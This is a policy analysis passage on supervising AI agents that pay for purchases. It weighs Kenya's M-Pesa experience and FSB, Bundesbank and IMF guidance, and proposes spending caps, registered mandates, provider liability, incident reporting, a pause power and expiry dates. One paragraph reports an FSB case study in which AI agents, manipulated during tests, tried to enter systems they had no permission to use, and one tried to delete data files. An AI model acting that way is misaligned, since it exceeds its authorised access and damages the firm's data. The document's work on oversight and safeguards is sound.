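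The two positions are closer than they appear, because Kenya also questioned Safaricom for six months before the launch. They differ on which safeguards can wait until after launch. A good test is whether the supervisor would learn anything useful about a safeguard by watching the service operate. It could learn which shops mislead AI agents and what customers complain about, but it doesn't need a trial to know that some purchases will be wrong and that someone will have to cover the losses.

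### Guidance under existing law

Newnham reports that many financial regulators, instead of writing new laws, have explained how their existing powers apply to AI. Malaysia's central bank, Bank Negara Malaysia, has proposed principles for responsible AI to supplement the law. Guidance is quick to issue and easy to revise. Kenya's payments law, by comparison, took effect seven years after M-Pesa's launch.

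The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, has also chosen guidance. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the FSB's final report of October 2026 sets out 12 voluntary practices, covering areas such as testing, human oversight and reliance on outside suppliers. It also lets smaller firms take a lighter approach.

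The Financial Stability Board's June 2026 draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, suggests specific safeguards for AI agents that move customers' money. Firms could require human approval for transactions above a set value, prevent AI agents from accessing payment systems directly, and record every transaction. They could also check whether the people who review an AI agent's proposals ever refuse one, since human approval is probably a weak safeguard if reviewers accept everything.

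The FSB strengthened its advice on AI agents in the final version. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must ask a person. The FSB also dropped a recommendation to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees" and warned that they "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". The change was sensible because a manager who thinks of software as an employee may expect it to query an order of fifty apples for one household, as a new employee probably would. In one of the FSB's case studies, described by DIGIT, a large life insurer found that AI agents could be manipulated during tests into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one tried to delete data files.

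Financial firms would like all this to remain voluntary. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) told the FSB that its practices should not become prescriptive rules, and welcomed its recognition that failing to adopt AI also carries risks. Large banks have the resources to work out what a flexible principle requires, but a small supervisor may have to argue about it with every applicant, which takes longer than enforcing a numerical rule.

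Guidance also cannot change who is legally liable. In Kenya, for example, a guidance note could not remove the exclusions of liability that the 2014 regulations allow. Malaysia's approach therefore suits countries that already have sensible legal rules for mistaken payments, which many countries with recent payment laws lack.

### Fixed rules at the point of payment

Davidovic and Tourpe separate the AI model from the fixed rules that authorise payments. For a small authority this may be the most useful idea in the debate, because staff can test the rules without understanding the model. (Their IMF note gives their own views and does not set out to prescribe policy.)

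*Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, compares such limits to a direct-debit mandate, which lets a company collect money from a customer's account. But a mandate names the company, while an AI agent may choose the shop itself. Customers in the euro area can also reclaim an ordinary direct debit within eight weeks without giving a reason. A country that copied the limits but not the refunds would leave out much of what makes direct debits safe for customers.

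A payment can follow fixed rules even if the customer didn't want the goods. Asking the customer to approve larger payments catches some mistakes, but Davidovic and Tourpe warn that human approval is not enough when failures come quickly or in clusters. They add that waiting for approval can cause problems in systems that depend on payments arriving on time. Such delays matter more for large transfers between banks than for grocery purchases.

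### Waiting, and what it costs

Waiting is a better option now than it was for Kenya in 2007, because other countries, including the UK and India, are doing some of the regulatory work. The Bundesbank reports that payments by AI agents have a small market share and are mostly at an early stage.

The Bundesbank nevertheless wants central banks to understand these payments now and calls for clear requirements on how to handle decisions based on probabilities. It worries that Europe will depend on a few foreign companies for access to payments. Most small countries would depend on the same companies and have even less influence over them.

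Waiting also does not help customers who connect a foreign assistant on their own. An authority that decides to wait should at least tell the public who bears the loss if such an assistant makes a mistake.

AI agents may most benefit people who struggle to shop or use financial services. Davidovic and Tourpe suggest that agents could help people compare products, fees and terms. Someone who cannot read well or see a screen might be able to order by speaking. A kiosk owner might be able to buy stock without closing the shop. Daly (2026), in *Fed's Waller Eyes Agentic AI Commerce*, reports that US Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller considers business purchases well suited to AI agents because these purchases often recur and already have approved suppliers and budgets.

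Nobody appears to have measured these benefits for poor customers. A delay would probably harm them less than a similar delay to M-Pesa would have. M-Pesa worked on basic phones and gave people without bank accounts a new way to receive help from relatives. An AI agent is most useful to people who can already pay by phone and whose local shops sell online.

A supervisor can make a rough estimate of the cost:

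cost of delay = customers × net benefit per customer per month × months of delay

In a made-up example, 300,000 customers would each gain $1 a month from using an AI agent, so a year's delay would cost them $3.6 million. But if each customer spends $60 a month through the agent and it pays 5% too much, the extra $3 turns the gain into a loss of $2 a month, and the same delay saves them $7.2 million. A central bank therefore cannot know whether delay is harmful until it knows how well the agent shops, and it can learn this sooner from a small trial than by waiting.

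A central bank could also delay only some uses of AI agents. Waller distinguishes assisted shopping, in which the agent finds the goods and the buyer stays in control, from delegated shopping, in which the agent also pays. If the central bank delayed only delegated shopping, customers would still get help finding and comparing goods, and would lose only the convenience of not approving each purchase.

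### A minimum regime for a small team

Permission before regulation can suit an AI agent that a licensed company brings to the central bank, provided the limits and the rules on losses are in place first. The six measures below are roughly the minimum needed to make this reasonably safe. There seem to be no published staffing figures for such a regime, so the table gives rough estimates for the first year of supervising one service.

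| Measure | Support for it | Staff days | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | M-Pesa's limits and India's UPI | 15 | Customers use several wallets, or companies press for a higher cap |
| Registered mandate | India's planned register of AI agents, and Waller on proof of authority | 50 | Customers approve vague mandates without reading them |
| Licensed local firm liable for losses | Ant International's guarantee, and India's delay over liability and other risks | 60 | The firm cannot pay, or customers do not notice their losses |
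| Incident reports | Ghana's nil returns, and the Financial Stability Board on sharing incidents | 50 | The firm misses or hides problems |
| Power to pause | Kenya's suspension of Worldcoin, and Davidovic and Tourpe | 10 | Officials act too late, or criminals trigger it |
| Expiry date | Kenya's seven-year wait for rules, and its sandbox for investment products | 30 | Officials extend the permission automatically |

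The work totals 215 days, about one specialist's working year. Much of it would be repeated for each new service, so four services could occupy all four payment specialists and leave nobody to supervise mobile money. A small central bank should therefore admit one or two services at first. If it cannot spare even one person, it could charge applicants a fee that covers the post. In the example above, delaying a useful service by a year would cost customers far more than a specialist's salary.

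### What the cap and the mandate should contain

The cap should cover all of a customer's AI agents together, but each wallet provider could enforce it only on its own accounts. A small authority would probably have to accept this limit, because tracking customers across providers would take data and staff it does not have.

The rules should also stop AI agents from borrowing on the customer's behalf. AFI's Newnham warns of AI agents that offer predatory short-term loans to people who have overspent. Davidovic and Tourpe report that critics have already accused some AI-driven finance apps of promoting borrowing when a customer's balance runs low. Given Kenya's experience with lending apps, a supervisor does not need to wait for this problem to appear in its own figures.

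Waller says that sellers will also need proof of the AI agent's authority, not just proof that the buyer is authorized to pay. A registered mandate can provide proof of the agent's authority. The FSB's draft suggests giving each AI agent its own identifier, which would link a payment to the software that made it. The register should also contain the customer's original request, for use in disputes.

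The provider should keep this register and let the supervisor inspect it. A national database of households' requests would attract criminals and give a young data protection authority another large risk to oversee. The provider could delete the requests once the deadline for disputes has passed.

Officials would spend most of the 50 days for mandates on telephone calls. Checking 100 purchases a month for 20 minutes each would take them about four working days. With a sample that small, they would find common faults but could easily miss rare ones.

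### Making one company pay

The local bank or wallet provider that connects the AI agent should refund the customer first and then recover what it can from the AI developer. Customers could then complain to a single company, which the supervisor could punish. The FSB's draft mentions warranties and indemnities from outside AI suppliers, which could help the provider recover the money, but a small wallet provider may struggle to get such terms from a large foreign developer.

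Liability can partly make up for a supervisor's lack of staff, because a provider that must refund purchases that go wrong has a reason to test its AI agent carefully even if no inspector visits. Suppose 100,000 customers each make four purchases a month through an AI agent, one purchase in 100 goes wrong, and the average refund is $15. Refunds would cost the provider $60,000 a month, and halving the error rate would save it $30,000 a month.

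The incentive weakens when customers do not notice a loss, so the monthly calls should include a price comparison. Some customers would also claim refunds for food they had eaten. A provider could limit this by requiring customers to claim within a few days and return unused goods, though a supervisor should watch for conditions that make honest claims impossible.

The most serious risk is that no company will accept these terms. Ant International's guarantee suggests that some would, at least for business customers. If every applicant refuses, the supervisor will have learned that companies do not trust their own AI agents enough to pay for the agents' mistakes, and could reasonably allow only assisted shopping.

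### Reports that arrive before the losses

A provider should report any hijacked AI agent, and any fault that affects many customers, within a day. It should also send monthly totals, even when nothing has happened. The FSB's draft encourages firms to share near misses as well as incidents. For AI agents, the most useful near misses are payments that the fixed rules blocked.

Suppose the rules normally refuse 2 of every 1,000 proposed payments, and after a model update they refuse 10. No customer has lost money on the refused payments, but the AI agent is behaving differently and is probably also making mistakes that stay within the limits. The provider can count refusals automatically at almost no cost, but the count will not reveal a fault that leaves every payment within the mandate.

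### The power to pause

Pausing AI agents is much less disruptive than closing a mobile money service. If Kenya's central bank had closed M-Pesa in 2012, millions of people would have lost their usual way to send and receive money. If it paused AI agents on M-Pesa, customers could still enter a PIN and pay for themselves. An official is more likely to use the power to pause agents because it would not leave people without food or bus fare.

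Davidovic and Tourpe explain that similar "kill switches" in automated trading rely on regulated firms and central control. AI agents may work across several platforms, so a single switch might not reach all of them. A badly designed switch could also fail when needed, or give criminals a way to shut the service down. Davidovic and Tourpe recommend spreading control across the payment system and responding in stages, for example:

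1. The customer disconnects one AI agent.
2. The provider blocks a suspicious shop or withdraws a faulty model version.
3. The provider stops all new payments by AI agents.
4. The supervisor orders that stop if the provider has not acted.

The provider would have to start most pauses itself, because a small central bank has nobody on duty at night. At 10,000 payments a day, a fault that appeared at 5 p.m. on Friday could affect about 27,000 payments by 9 a.m. on Monday. The licence should therefore require an automatic pause when refusals or refund claims pass a set level. It should also name the officials who can order a pause, and state that the order applies at once even if the provider appeals.

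Acting quickly will cause some false alarms. A competitor could file hundreds of fake complaints to trigger a pause, so the automatic test should count a complaint only if the customer made a matching payment. Even a justified pause would harm some people, such as a blind customer whose AI agent orders medicine. The provider should offer them help by phone, and should let shops collect payment for orders they have already accepted. The supervisor could rehearse a pause with the provider twice a year, in about two days each time.

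### An expiry date with a credible default

Kenya's letter of no objection set no deadline for the central bank to replace it with rules. Permission for AI agents could instead expire after 18 months. Before then, the central bank would have to grant a full licence, write new rules, end the service, or extend the trial once and publish its reasons.

What happens if officials miss the deadline matters more than its length. If the permission continues, the deadline has little effect, as with the Kenyan lenders that apparently stayed in business while their licence applications were pending. If the whole service stops overnight, customers will complain to ministers, and the central bank will probably give in. A more credible default would stop the provider from signing up new customers or raising its cap, but let existing customers keep using the service for another three months. The company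 would press for a decision so that it could grow again, and no customer would lose the service without warning.

An expiry date on a permission may discourage companies from investing. Safaricom wanted a firmer assurance than Kenya's officials first offered, and a company today may not build a product that it could have to withdraw in 18 months. The central bank can reduce that uncertainty by publishing its tests on the first day, such as the highest acceptable share of unwanted purchases and the longest acceptable wait for a refund. But it should not promise a licence to every company that passes, because criminals may not attack a service until it has grown.
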